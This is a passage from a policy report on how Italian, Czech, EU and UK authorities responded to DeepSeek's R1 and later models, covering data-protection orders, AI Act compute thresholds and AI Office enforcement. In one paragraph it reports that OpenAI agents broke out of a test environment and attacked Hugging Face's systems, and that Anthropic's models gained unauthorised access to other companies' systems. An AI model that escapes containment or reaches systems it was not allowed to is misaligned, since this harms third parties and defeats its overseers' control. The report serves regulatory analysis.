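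DeepSeek also promised to filter low-quality material out of its training data more carefully, use further training to reduce false answers, and connect its models to current sources of information. No other European measure against DeepSeek in 2025 addressed how the company trains its models. But the AGCM's decision set no figure for how far false answers must fall, so a breach would be hard to prove. The promise also concerns accuracy, and a model that makes fewer mistakes is, if anything, more useful to someone who wants help with a weapon. The decision did not require DeepSeek to change or withdraw the weights that people had already downloaded.

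The AGCM's decision is hard to reconcile with the Garante's order. The Garante had forbidden DeepSeek to process the data of people in Italy, and eleven months later the AGCM approved the wording of a notice that Italians would see when they signed up. In its decision, the AGCM did not mention the order and recorded only that DeepSeek had voluntarily removed its app from the Italian stores.

A third Italian body, the communications regulator AGCOM, also claimed jurisdiction over the case. The AGCM had to ask AGCOM for an opinion, but AGCOM declined to give one. *Delibera 273/25/CONS* (2025) instead treated the conduct as a matter for AGCOM, which oversees the DSA in Italy. AGCOM reasoned, in a passage the AGCM quotes, that DeepSeek works in effect as a search engine. The AGCM's officials tested this by typing "Hi, how are you?" into DeepSeek and Google. Google returned links to a song by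 Dalida, while DeepSeek replied that it was well and asked how they were. The AGCM concluded that a chatbot is not a search engine, and that consumer law gave the AGCM jurisdiction in any event. AGCOM reserved the right to act later.

### The Czech warning and bans on official devices

Several European governments restricted DeepSeek on their employees' equipment. The Czech cyber-security agency, NÚKIB, counted ten countries and territories that had taken measures against DeepSeek's products by 4 April 2025, including the Netherlands, Denmark and Norway. Most of these measures were bans or restrictions for government staff, according to its *Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek* (2025).

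The Czech government banned DeepSeek's products in the state administration on 9 July 2025, according to Radio Prague International's *Cyber Office warns against using products from Chinese company DeepSeek*. The next day, NÚKIB published a warning to a wider group, the operators of critical infrastructure, essential services and other important information systems. The warning was not a ban, but Czech law requires these operators to take such a warning into account in their risk assessments, and NÚKIB told them to rate the threat as "High". They could then decide how to respond. Members of the public could still use the app.

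NÚKIB's main concern was espionage. It cited China's 2017 intelligence law, which requires every organisation to support the state's intelligence services, and a 2021 rule that requires technology makers to report security flaws to a ministry within two days and forbids them to tell foreigners. It also blamed Chinese state hackers for attacks on the Czech foreign ministry since 2022. It found that DeepSeek's iPhone app sent some data unencrypted, and noted that researchers had found an unprotected DeepSeek database with more than a million lines of logs, including users' chats and secret keys.

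The warning covered DeepSeek's API as well as its app and website, partly because people may use the API through another product without knowing it. The Garante and the Berlin commissioner had concentrated on the chatbot.

NÚKIB exempted DeepSeek's open-source models, provided that an organisation runs them locally and they cannot communicate with DeepSeek's servers. This was the clearest statement about the weights by any of these authorities. Charles University in Prague applied the same distinction in its *Prohibition of use of DeepSeek products*. It banned the app, the website and the API for work on its own devices and on private devices connected to its network, but let staff and researchers keep using the open models.

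The exemption addresses the worry about data flowing to China, but it deals less well with flaws in the model itself, such as the weakness to planted instructions that CAISI later found in R1-0528, because local copies have the same flaws. NÚKIB described the exempt models as ones whose entire source code is public and open to analysis, but R1 is open-weight, not fully open-source, and nobody can read its parameters as they would read a program.

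NÚKIB's *Warning* (2025), issued on 3 September, was broader and covered transfers of data to China and the remote administration of systems from there. It placed DeepSeek within a more general policy on dependence on Chinese technology.

### Where the cases stand

By the autumn of 2026 only the AGCM had formally closed its case. Digital Policy Alert's *Italy* (2025), an entry in a database of digital regulation, still listed the Garante's case as under investigation in May 2026 and recorded nothing new since the order. PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations* (2026) reports that the AGCM publicised its settlement again on 30 April 2026, together with similar ones for two other chatbot companies.

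| Measure | Could people still use the service? | Effect on the weights | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garante's order, January 2025 | The app left Italian stores before the order; the website apparently still worked in December 2025 | None | Investigation open in May 2026, limitation still in force |
| Questions from Ireland, France, Belgium and the Netherlands, early 2025 | Yes | None | No public decision |
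| Berlin notice, June 2025 | Yes, the app was still in German stores in August 2025 | None | Google refused; Apple gave no public answer |
| AGCM case, opened April 2025 | Yes, through the website | A promise of fewer false answers from DeepSeek's models, nothing on files already released | Closed in December 2025, with binding promises |
| Czech government ban and NÚKIB warning, July 2025 | Yes, except in the state administration and wherever an operator chose to ban it | NÚKIB exempted local copies | No public sign of withdrawal |

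### Filling a gap, or doing an ordinary job

The privacy authorities acted on DeepSeek when hardly any other European regulator could. Romano notes that the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models did not apply until 2 August 2025, six months after the Garante's order. The order therefore rested only on the GDPR and Italy's privacy code. She expects the Garante would have demanded more, especially on transparency, if the AI Act had already applied. BDK Advokati's *AI hallucinations as a consumer protection issue* (2025) makes a milder version of this argument about the AGCM, citing its cases as examples of how existing law can complement the AI Act.

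DeepSeek had launched a chatbot across Europe without a representative there, a privacy policy in local languages or a clear account of what it did with people's data. No specialist AI regulator was in a position to intervene, but Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, objected within days, and DeepSeek withdrew its app from the Italian app stores.

These authorities used their ordinary powers for ordinary purposes, and both would have had the same complaints about a much weaker model. A Chinese clothing shop that sold to Italians could have broken all seven articles the Garante cited. Before DeepSeek, the Garante had fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, €20 million in 2022 and restricted ChatGPT in 2023. The AGCM obtained promises about false answers from Mistral, a French company, as well as from DeepSeek.

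DeepSeek could have resolved most of the Italian and German complaints without changing R1, by appointing a representative in Dublin, translating its privacy policy into every EU language and moving European users' data to servers in Frankfurt. The authorities therefore filled a gap in the supervision of a new consumer service, but they did not supervise the dangers of the model and were not legally required to.

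In December 2024 the EDPB adopted an opinion accepting that a data-protection authority may, as a last resort, order a developer to erase an AI model that it trained unlawfully on personal data. No authority tried this with R1. Such an order would have applied to DeepSeek's own copy of the weights, and the authority would first have needed to know what personal data DeepSeek had trained on. The Garante asked about this on 28 January 2025, but its order two days later contains no finding on the answer.

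## The EU AI Act and the AI Office's questions about open-weight models

The EU also has a law on the dangers of AI models themselves, separate from its rules on users' data. The AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, has rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which companies build into many products. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises their developers. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists large-scale harms that the most advanced of these models may cause, including cyber-attacks, manipulation of people, loss of control over the models, damage to fundamental rights, and incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. The Act calls these systemic risks, and most of them are also frontier AI risks.

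Of all European bodies, the AI Office had the remit closest to the dangers of a model like R1. But the rules for general-purpose models did not yet apply when DeepSeek released R1, the Office could not enforce them until August 2026, and DeepSeek has until August 2027 to make R1 comply.

### Why the AI Office could not act in January 2025

The AI Act takes effect in stages, to give companies and regulators time to prepare.

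| Date | What begins | Consequence for R1 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | The Act comes into force | None |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI, such as social scoring | None for the model itself |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models | None yet, because R1 was already on the market |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office's powers to demand information, test models and order changes, and the Commission's power to fine | Limited, because DeepSeek still has time to comply |
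| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 | DeepSeek must meet whatever duties apply to R1 |

In January 2025 the AI Office was still drafting a code of practice with companies and researchers, which sets out how a developer can meet its duties under the Act. DeepSeek took no part in the drafting, according to CSIS. The AI Office could have sent DeepSeek questions about R1's safeguards, but DeepSeek would have been free not to answer. The GDPR had applied since 2018, so ten days after R1's release the Garante could order the company to stop processing Italians' data.

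Although the duties began in August 2025, the AI Office could only engage with developers informally for another year, as Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Developers of models placed on the market before August 2025 also received two extra years to comply. These models include R1 and R1-0528, the revised version from May 2025, because Commission guidelines published in July 2025 treat uploading a model to a public library as placing it on the market. DeepSeek therefore has until August 2027, two and a half years after R1's release, to comply.

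That wait matters less now that DeepSeek has replaced R1 with a considerably stronger model, V4, which came out in 2026 and had no such grace period. The timetable's main effect was to prevent the AI Office from intervening in early 2025, when DeepSeek was deciding how to release its reasoning models and other companies were deciding whether to imitate it.

### How R1 compares with the Act's threshold

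The Act puts its strictest duties on general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* explains that, under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication.

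DeepSeek has published enough about V3, R1's base model, for anyone to estimate its training computation. Researchers commonly use this approximation:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The model performs about two operations per parameter to process each token, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. Only the parameters that process each token count, which for V3 means 37 billion. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the result is:

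6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

V3 therefore reached about a third of the 10²⁵ threshold. The formula leaves out some computation, such as comparing tokens with one another, but V3 would reach the threshold only if the omitted computation were about twice as large as everything in the formula.

Turning V3 into R1 added little to the total training compute. By DeepSeek's figures, this stage cost about a twentieth as much as training V3. If each dollar of chip rental bought the same number of operations in both stages, turning V3 into R1 took about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP, which brings the total to about 3.5 × 10²⁴. The true figure is probably lower, because generating long answers during training uses chips less efficiently than processing existing text.

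V3's training compute fell below the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP largely because the model uses only some of its 671 billion parameters for each token. If it had used all of them, the same training would have taken about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, six times the threshold. With V3's actual design, DeepSeek would have needed about 45 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, roughly three times as many as it used.

Computation is a convenient measure for a regulator because developers reserve chips long before they train a large model, so they know roughly how much computation they will use. They must notify the AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold, though they can still argue that their model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. But computation is only an indirect sign of what a model can do. The presumption of systemic risk did not apply to R1, even though it came close to the best American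 models.

### Whether to move the threshold

The Commission acknowledged this problem in the spring of 2025. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Pinsent Masons that many models had probably passed the threshold, but that DeepSeek had shown a developer could reach the frontier with less computing power. He said the threshold should change over time, and that benchmarks and other indicators of capability should supplement it. Article 51 requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary to keep up with technology.

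Regnier's two observations support opposite changes to the threshold. Raising it would exclude some of the many models that now exceed it, but covering models like R1 would require lowering it. Pinsent Masons thought an increase would fit the political mood, because Commission president Ursula von der Leyen had promised to cut red tape on AI and the American government was attacking European regulation.

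Lowering the threshold would not have been a good solution. To cover R1, the Commission would have had to set it below about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That would also have put the strictest duties on weaker models from companies that had given regulators no particular cause for concern. For example, Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, which by the same formula took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is almost twice R1's total, though the Llama model reasons much less well.

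The Commission's July 2025 guidelines kept the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, so they brought R1 no closer to the Act's strict rules. They also introduced a much lower figure, 10²³ FLOP, as a sign that a model that generates text, speech, images or video is general-purpose. R1's training compute was about 35 times that figure, which leaves little doubt that the Act's basic rules apply to it.

### Designation by capability

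The Commission can also decide to put a model in the systemic-risk class, even if its training took less than 10²⁵ FLOP, when it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities. An annex to the Act lists the factors it must consider, including the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, the amount of computation and the number of users. The Scientific Panel, made up of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office, can prompt a review by sending the Office an alert about a model.

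R1 looked like a plausible candidate for designation. It had far more parameters than most models, its maths and programming scores were near the frontier, and DeepSeek's app had reached the top of the download charts. Pinsent Masons thought it "highly likely" that the Commission would at least consider designating a mainstream product like DeepSeek. But nobody had shown that R1 could help an attacker do something they couldn't do without it.

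European officials also told CSIS that DeepSeek's success could start a race to the bottom, in which companies cut corners on basic safeguards to release similar small models as fast as possible. They worried too that the Chinese government might use R1 for surveillance or military purposes. The AI Act can do little about that, since it does not apply to what the Chinese state does in China. Preventing a race to the bottom is closer to the Act's purpose. If a developer can match the frontier with a third of the training compute set as the threshold, and so avoid the duty to test for systemic risks, it saves money over a competitor above it, which gives others a reason to do the same.

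Designation would remove that advantage, but it could also burden European companies. As CSIS points out, lawmakers had expected only a handful of developers to face the strictest rules. If the Commission designated R1, it would struggle to justify leaving out European start-ups that used the same methods with similar results. Mistral, the leading French developer, had praised R1 and called DeepSeek a company much like itself.

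CSIS recommended that the AI Office treat R1 as a general-purpose model in its own right, so that R1 and similar models would at least have to meet the rules on transparency and copyright. CSIS presented this as the best way to reduce R1's safety and security problems. That is doubtful, because a developer can meet both sets of rules without testing its model for dangerous capabilities or adding safeguards.

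The Commission does not appear to have designated R1. It would have gained little by doing so in 2025, because DeepSeek would still have had until August 2027 to comply. For a newer model such as V4, the duties would start at once.

### What the open-source exemption covers

The Act gives developers of open-source models lighter duties. A model qualifies if its licence lets people access, use, modify and distribute it, and if the developer publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use it. R1 seems to meet these conditions even though DeepSeek has not published the complete training data, because the Act does not require developers to publish it.

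| Duty | Ordinary model | Open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the AI Office and for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
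| Test the model and reduce systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Protect the model and its hardware against attack | No | No | Yes |

CSIS doubts that DeepSeek can claim the exemption. The Act's preamble excludes models that a company "monetises", including by using personal data for anything except improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. DeepSeek's privacy policy allowed wider uses, such as "tasks in the public interest". This argument is weaker because the policy covers DeepSeek's app and website, not the downloaded weights, and DeepSeek does not require people to hand over data in return for the files.

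Whether R1 keeps the open-source exemption hardly matters for frontier risk. If R1 lost it, DeepSeek would have to write technical documentation and appoint a representative, but the Act still wouldn't require it to find out whether the model can help someone make a weapon. That duty applies only to models in the systemic-risk class. The exemption doesn't cover that class, so open-weight models in it must meet the same requirements as closed ones.

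Some of those requirements fit open-weight models poorly. A company that publishes its weights has no reason to guard them against theft, and it cannot monitor how people use the copies. Only the duty to assess and reduce risks could make a difference, provided the developer carries it out before release. A developer that found a serious danger at that point could delay publication, remove the dangerous knowledge from the model or offer the model only through its own servers.

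### When someone who changes R1 becomes responsible for it

The Act's duties fall on the "provider" of a model, normally its developer. Many companies have adapted R1, but in early 2025 it was unclear how much a company had to change a model before it became the provider of a new one. It was even unclear whether R1 itself was a new model or a fine-tuned version of V3, meaning V3 with further training to adapt it to a purpose. CSIS warned that if the AI Office treated R1 as a fine-tuned version, R1 and its imitators could escape almost all of the Act. DeepSeek would only have had to add a description of its changes to V3's documentation.

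The July 2025 guidelines ruled out that option. They treat further training by the same company as part of the same model's lifecycle. DeepSeek is therefore the provider of both V3 and R1, and the computation for both counts towards one total.

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For R1, that threshold is about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly seven times what DeepSeek used to turn V3 into R1. A company could therefore repeat all of R1's reasoning training on top of R1 and stay well below the threshold.

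This is roughly what lawmakers intended. Sources in the European Parliament and the Council told CSIS that they had not wanted fine-tuning to trigger all the duties immediately. For example, a law firm that fine-tunes GPT-4 on thousands of court decisions should not have to document the whole of GPT-4. The rule saves small companies a lot of work.

But the amount of computation used to modify a model is a poor measure of how dangerous the modification is. Training a model to stop refusing harmful requests takes a tiny fraction of the computation used to build it. Someone who did this to R1 and published the result would not become the altered model's provider, and so would have no duties under the rules for general-purpose models. DeepSeek would have no control over the altered copy. The Act can still require DeepSeek to consider such misuse in advance, but only if R1 or a successor is in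 the systemic-risk class.

Microsoft has gone beyond what the test seems to require by publishing a training summary for MAI-DS-R1, its modified version of R1. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a register kept by AIAL, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, includes that summary but has no entry for R1 itself, whose summary is not due until August 2027.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office's powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and later that month it sent formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, reported that the Commission had sent them that week. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely,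 because Euractiv reported the requests before 29 August and Mätzler's firm represents developers in their dealings with the AI Office.

One set of requests covered safety and security. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that she wanted to know how companies prevented people, or an AI, from stealing their models. The Commission also asked how much access companies gave outside evaluators, what they did with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitored the use of their models after release. The other set covered compliance with the rules on copyright and training data, and went to developers that had not published a training summary or had not replied to earlier informal questions.

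Accounts differ on how many companies received the questions. Euractiv and Mondaq write that more than 30 received the copyright questions alone. Virkkunen later said that about ten companies received the safety questions and about 20 the copyright questions, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko*. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that the Commission had confirmed sending requests to more than 30 companies across both subjects combined. The last two accounts roughly agree, so the total is probably about 30.

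The safety questions reflect the events of that summer. In July 2026, during a test, AI agents from OpenAI broke out of their secure environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to other companies' systems. Both companies develop closed models, so it makes sense to ask them about theft and monitoring. The AI Office would learn much less by asking the same questions of a company like DeepSeek, which gives its weights away and cannot see how people use them.

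The question about outside evaluators is also different for open-weight models, since anyone can test them without asking the developer. It would be more useful to know what tests DeepSeek ran before it published a model, whether it ran them without its service's safety filter, and what result would have made it withhold the weights.

### Whether DeepSeek received one

The Commission did not name the companies at first. In remarks reported on 9 October 2026, Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them. According to TVN24, she also confirmed that Chinese companies were among them. She did not name the Chinese companies. DeepSeek may have received a request, but no public source confirms it.

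The evidence on DeepSeek's compliance is mixed. It has published a training summary for V4, so it may not have been among the companies the Commission was pursuing over missing summaries, but it could also have published the summary because the AI Office asked for it. AIAL rates the document D+ for both transparency and usefulness, on a scale from A+ to F. In the register, only Midjourney's summary and the one for Microsoft's Phi-4 have a lower transparency grade. The leading American developers do not score well either. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, has a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

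Whether DeepSeek received the safety questions depends on how the AI Office classes V4. Mätzler writes that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under the strict rules in Article 55. Virkkunen said the safety questions had gone to companies with the most advanced models. CAISI had called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested, so DeepSeek would be an obvious choice for any list of ten that included Chinese developers. But Virkkunen also told Euractiv that the Commission had skipped some companies because it was already in close contact with them.

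The summary for V4 is still a change from January 2025, when DeepSeek told the Garante that EU law did not apply to it. In another sign of this change, DeepSeek appointed an EU data protection representative in late May 2025, as the GDPR requires (Christakis and Raj, 2026, *DeepSeek One Year Later*).

### What the AI Office could do to DeepSeek

Christoph describes three powers the AI Office can use in turn. Under Article 91 it can demand documents and information. If these are not enough, or if the Scientific Panel has raised an alert, Article 92 lets it test the model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. Under Article 93 it can require the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it.

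For an open-weight model, the second power is the easiest to use, because the AI Office can download the files without permission. It could have tested R1 this way in January 2025, as any laboratory could, but it would have had no power to act on the result.

The third power is harder to apply. On 11 September 2026, in answer to a question about OpenAI's agents, Regnier said the Commission could "in extreme cases" restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). OpenAI could obey a recall by switching off access to a model on its own servers. DeepSeek could take down its app, its API and its Hugging Face page, but it could not retrieve the copies people already hold. Article 93 is also addressed to model providers, so an order to DeepSeek would not directly bind a European company that runs R1 on its own machines.

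The highest fine under Article 101 is 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the limit for a company with a turnover below €500 million is €15 million. The 7% maximum given in some reports applies instead to prohibited uses of AI such as social scoring (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

Lawyers also disagree about the penalty for ignoring a request for information. Mondaq puts it at the full 3% of turnover or €15 million, which is right because Article 101 lists failure to supply information among the breaches that can lead to that fine. Christoph puts it at 1% or €7.5 million. However, Mätzler notes that the AI Office titled its first letters "Simple request for information", and according to Euractiv it would have to send a second request before it could fine a company for not answering.

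The Commission could have trouble collecting a fine in China, as Berlin's data-protection commissioner expected to. The Commission's stronger threat is to exclude a company from the European market, but Christakis and Raj doubt that this worries DeepSeek much. They report that DeepSeek's downloads worldwide rose by 960% in the nine months after R1's release, while its market share in the West stayed low. Companies in Europe that build products on DeepSeek's models have more to lose from exclusion and might press DeepSeek to comply.

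### A unit of 36 people

The AI Office's unit for evaluating advanced models had 36 staff when the enforcement powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). They have to supervise every developer that offers such models in the EU, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese companies. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

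The AI Office's work has also grown. The Digital Omnibus, a law that came into force on 27 July 2026, gave it sole responsibility for some AI systems built on general-purpose models, including those that a developer builds on its own model. The law postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as software that ranks job applicants, but did not change the timetable for general-purpose models.

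The unit has some outside help from the Scientific Panel, which first met only in the summer of 2026, and from Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist whom the AI Office appointed as its lead scientific adviser. The Commission is also building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). So in September 2026, twenty months after R1's release, the EU was still setting up the facilities it would need to check a developer's claims about a dangerous model. According to TVN24, Virkkunen told reporters that models had become so advanced that evaluating them was increasingly difficult, and that the Commission had sent companies guidance on how outside evaluators should do it.

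By early October the Commission faced criticism within the EU over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Its attention remained on the American incidents, and according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about them in November. The Commission has announced no comparable step over an open-weight model.

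### DeepSeek's own conditions for releasing weights

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy that addresses several questions the AI Office would need to ask. It covers cyber-attacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes how DeepSeek assigns each new model to one of three tiers for each kind of risk.

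| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest existing open-weight model | The model passes the standard safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above that model, but below the frontier | Further analysis and safeguards, and approval by an internal committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Documented proof that the remaining risk is well below DeepSeek's red lines, and the committee's approval |

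The committee has at least seven members from management and teams such as safety, legal affairs and product, and it can invite outside experts, according to 刘 (2026), *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. DeepSeek also promises to test every model it plans to publish, and to do so without the safety filter that protects its own service. That filter had made a large difference to R1's results.

The AI Act may have influenced DeepSeek's policy. The policy's title refers to "systemic risk", a term used in the Act, and its four risk areas closely match four of the five that the Commission lists. But neither TechNode nor 刘 connects the policy with the Act, and DeepSeek could have written it for domestic reasons or because of its customers.

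The tiers have a weakness because they compare a model with its competitors. Each time another company publishes a stronger open-weight model, DeepSeek can release a more capable one under the lightest conditions. If several developers followed the same rule and one released a dangerous model after misjudging it, the others could publish models almost as dangerous with only the standard assessment. The red lines are supposed to set an absolute limit, but the policy lets DeepSeek decide whether a model is close to them.

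刘 notes that it is unclear whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with their commercial interests. The AI Act offers a way to hold DeepSeek to this one. If the AI Office found a serious systemic risk in a DeepSeek model and the company offered commitments to reduce it, the Commission could make those commitments legally binding under Article 93 and fine the company if it broke them.

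## What UK ministers and departments did

The AI Act does not apply in the UK, which had no comparable law on AI models when DeepSeek released R1. Ministers told the public to decide for themselves whether to use DeepSeek, and told Parliament that civil servants should use only approved AI tools for government work. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) later banned DeepSeek by name on its devices. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, wrote to the company but has announced no action since.

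### Advice to the public

Peter Kyle, then secretary of state for science, innovation and technology, discussed DeepSeek on the politics podcast The News Agents (2025) on 28 January 2025, the day after the company's app reached the top of Apple's American store. He said people needed to make their own choices because the government had not "had time to fully understand it", which he called a good reason to warn against it. He said the model had censorship built in, and that he had not downloaded the app and did not plan to. But he called DeepSeek's work "fantastic" and argued that the UK had everything it needed to do the same. He would not say whether the government was investigating DeepSeek, only that it routinely looked into such advances.

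The Guardian's *Experts urge caution over use of Chinese AI DeepSeek* (2025) reported the same day that officials were monitoring the app for any national security threat to data and would not hesitate to act if one emerged.

Feryal Clark, the minister for AI, gave similar advice in a Bloomberg interview on 31 January, reprinted in Claims Journal as *UK Warns DeepSeek Users of Data Risks But Won't Ban It Yet*. She called downloading the app "a personal choice" and advised people to find out how DeepSeek would use their data. She did not plan to download it either. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that officials were privately asking businesses to be careful about what they shared with DeepSeek and other Chinese AI apps, in case the Chinese state gained access to it. Clark did not mention that danger in her quoted remarks. Bloomberg noted that the Labour government wanted better relations with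 China to help the economy, which may explain the milder public tone, though no minister gave that reason.

Clark also talked about a voluntary code of practice on AI cyber security, which the UK was about to submit to a European standards body. The government had planned it long before DeepSeek's success. It was meant to help developers protect their systems from hackers and failures, not to address what a hacker might do with a model like R1.

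South Korea paused new downloads of the app in February. LBC's *DeepSeek usage a 'personal choice' for public, Government says* (2025) reports that on 17 February, after the pause, a spokesperson for Kyle's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) again called using the app a personal choice. The spokesperson added that new AI tools "must have security built in from the outset" to protect users' data, but announced no steps to make DeepSeek comply.

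### Kyle's speech in Munich

Kyle mentioned DeepSeek once in his speech at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*), as an example of how sudden and unpredictable innovation can be. The rest of the speech dealt with much graver risks than his podcast interview had. He talked about AI that could help people develop chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyber-attacks, and AI that could undermine human control.

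Kyle said American companies had led in taking security risks seriously, but that the government needed to scrutinise all models wherever they were developed. He had therefore told the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which he renamed in the same speech, to take a leading role in testing both open and closed models. Kyle did not say this instruction was a response to R1, though it looks like one because it came so soon after the model's release. He also did not say that R1 posed any of the dangers he described.

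Kyle promised that the tests would not be a "barrier to market access". He said the government would share the results with allies but could not discuss them publicly. AISI had a clear instruction to examine models like R1, but Kyle did not say who would act if it found something dangerous.

### The answers to Parliament

Ministers from five departments answered written parliamentary questions about DeepSeek in February and March 2025. MPs address such questions to a particular department, though the government can transfer them. Members of the House of Lords address theirs to the government as a whole, and the government decides which department will reply.

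| Date of answer | Department | Subject of the question | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February | Foreign Office | Links to the Chinese Communist Party, censorship, military use and political interference | Use is a personal choice; data go to China |
| 10 February | Home Office | The merits of banning its officials from using DeepSeek | Only approved tools may process government information |
| 11 February | Cabinet Office | The merits of a ban on government devices, in government buildings and for staff | The same |
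| 17 February | Foreign Office | Talks with American, EU and NATO counterparts about DeepSeek | The UK has regular dialogue with partners on new technologies |
| 26 February | DSIT | The risk to national security | AISI tests advanced models |
| 3 March | Cabinet Office | Australia's ban on government devices | Only approved tools, and apps need approval |
| 24 March | Cabinet Office | Whether it has banned DeepSeek | Only approved tools |
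| 24 March | Ministry of Defence | Whether it has banned DeepSeek | No comment on details; only approved tools, and apps need approval |
| 25 March | Foreign Office | Whether it has banned DeepSeek | Only approved tools |
| 25 March | Home Office | Whether it will ban DeepSeek | Only approved tools |

Lord Alton, a member of the House of Lords, asked the broadest of these questions and published the reply on his website (Alton, 2025, *CHINA & TIBET*). Baroness Chapman answered for the Foreign Office. According to Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary business, she said the public should use their discretion and read the advice of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security (Parallel Parliament, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). She said the NCSC could assess technologies, but the government could not comment on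 individual cases. Alton had asked about military use and political interference, but she did not address either.

Chapman also said that data put "into the model" would be sent to China and come under Chinese law. She treated DeepSeek as an online service and did not mention copies of R1 that other companies run themselves.

The government gave DSIT a different Lords question, on the risk to national security. Lord Vallance, then the science minister, replied that AISI tested advanced systems "wherever they come from", according to Parallel Parliament's *National Security* (2025). He did not say whether AISI had tested R1. The Foreign Office minister Stephen Doughty was just as general about his department's contacts with allies. He gave a one-sentence reply that did not mention DeepSeek, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

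### Approved tools and the question of a ban

The other answers concerned the government's own information. On 3 February, Alicia Kearns, a Conservative MP, asked the Home Office about a ban (UK Parliament's *Home Office*, 2025). Diana Johnson replied that the government had "a robust set of security policies", and that officials should process government information only with "corporately assured" tools (Parallel Parliament's *Home Office*, 2025), meaning tools the government has checked and approved for its own use. Abena Oppong-Asare gave almost the same answer for the Cabinet Office a day later (Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments*, 2025).

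In February 2025 Australia ordered its government bodies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems and prevent their use, including through the web. The government cited an "unacceptable risk" to national security and denied that the app's Chinese origin was the reason, according to the BBC's *Australia bans DeepSeek on government devices over security risk*.

An MP then asked the Cabinet Office what Australia's decision meant for British policy. Oppong-Asare replied that, under the government's rules for mobile devices, security and technology teams must approve any app before anyone downloads it onto an official device (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2025). She did not mention Australia or say whether the UK would follow it.

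This rule forbids staff from using any app until someone has checked and approved it, whereas a ban forbids only the apps it lists. If no department had approved DeepSeek, its app was already forbidden on official phones, and a ban naming it would have added little.

But the two rules Oppong-Asare described left gaps. Ministers did not say whether any department had approved DeepSeek. The rule on apps does not obviously cover a website an official opens in a browser, and the rule on assured tools applies only to government information. An official who used DeepSeek's website on a work laptop to find a recipe might break neither rule, though a department could still block the site. Australia's order explicitly covered web services.

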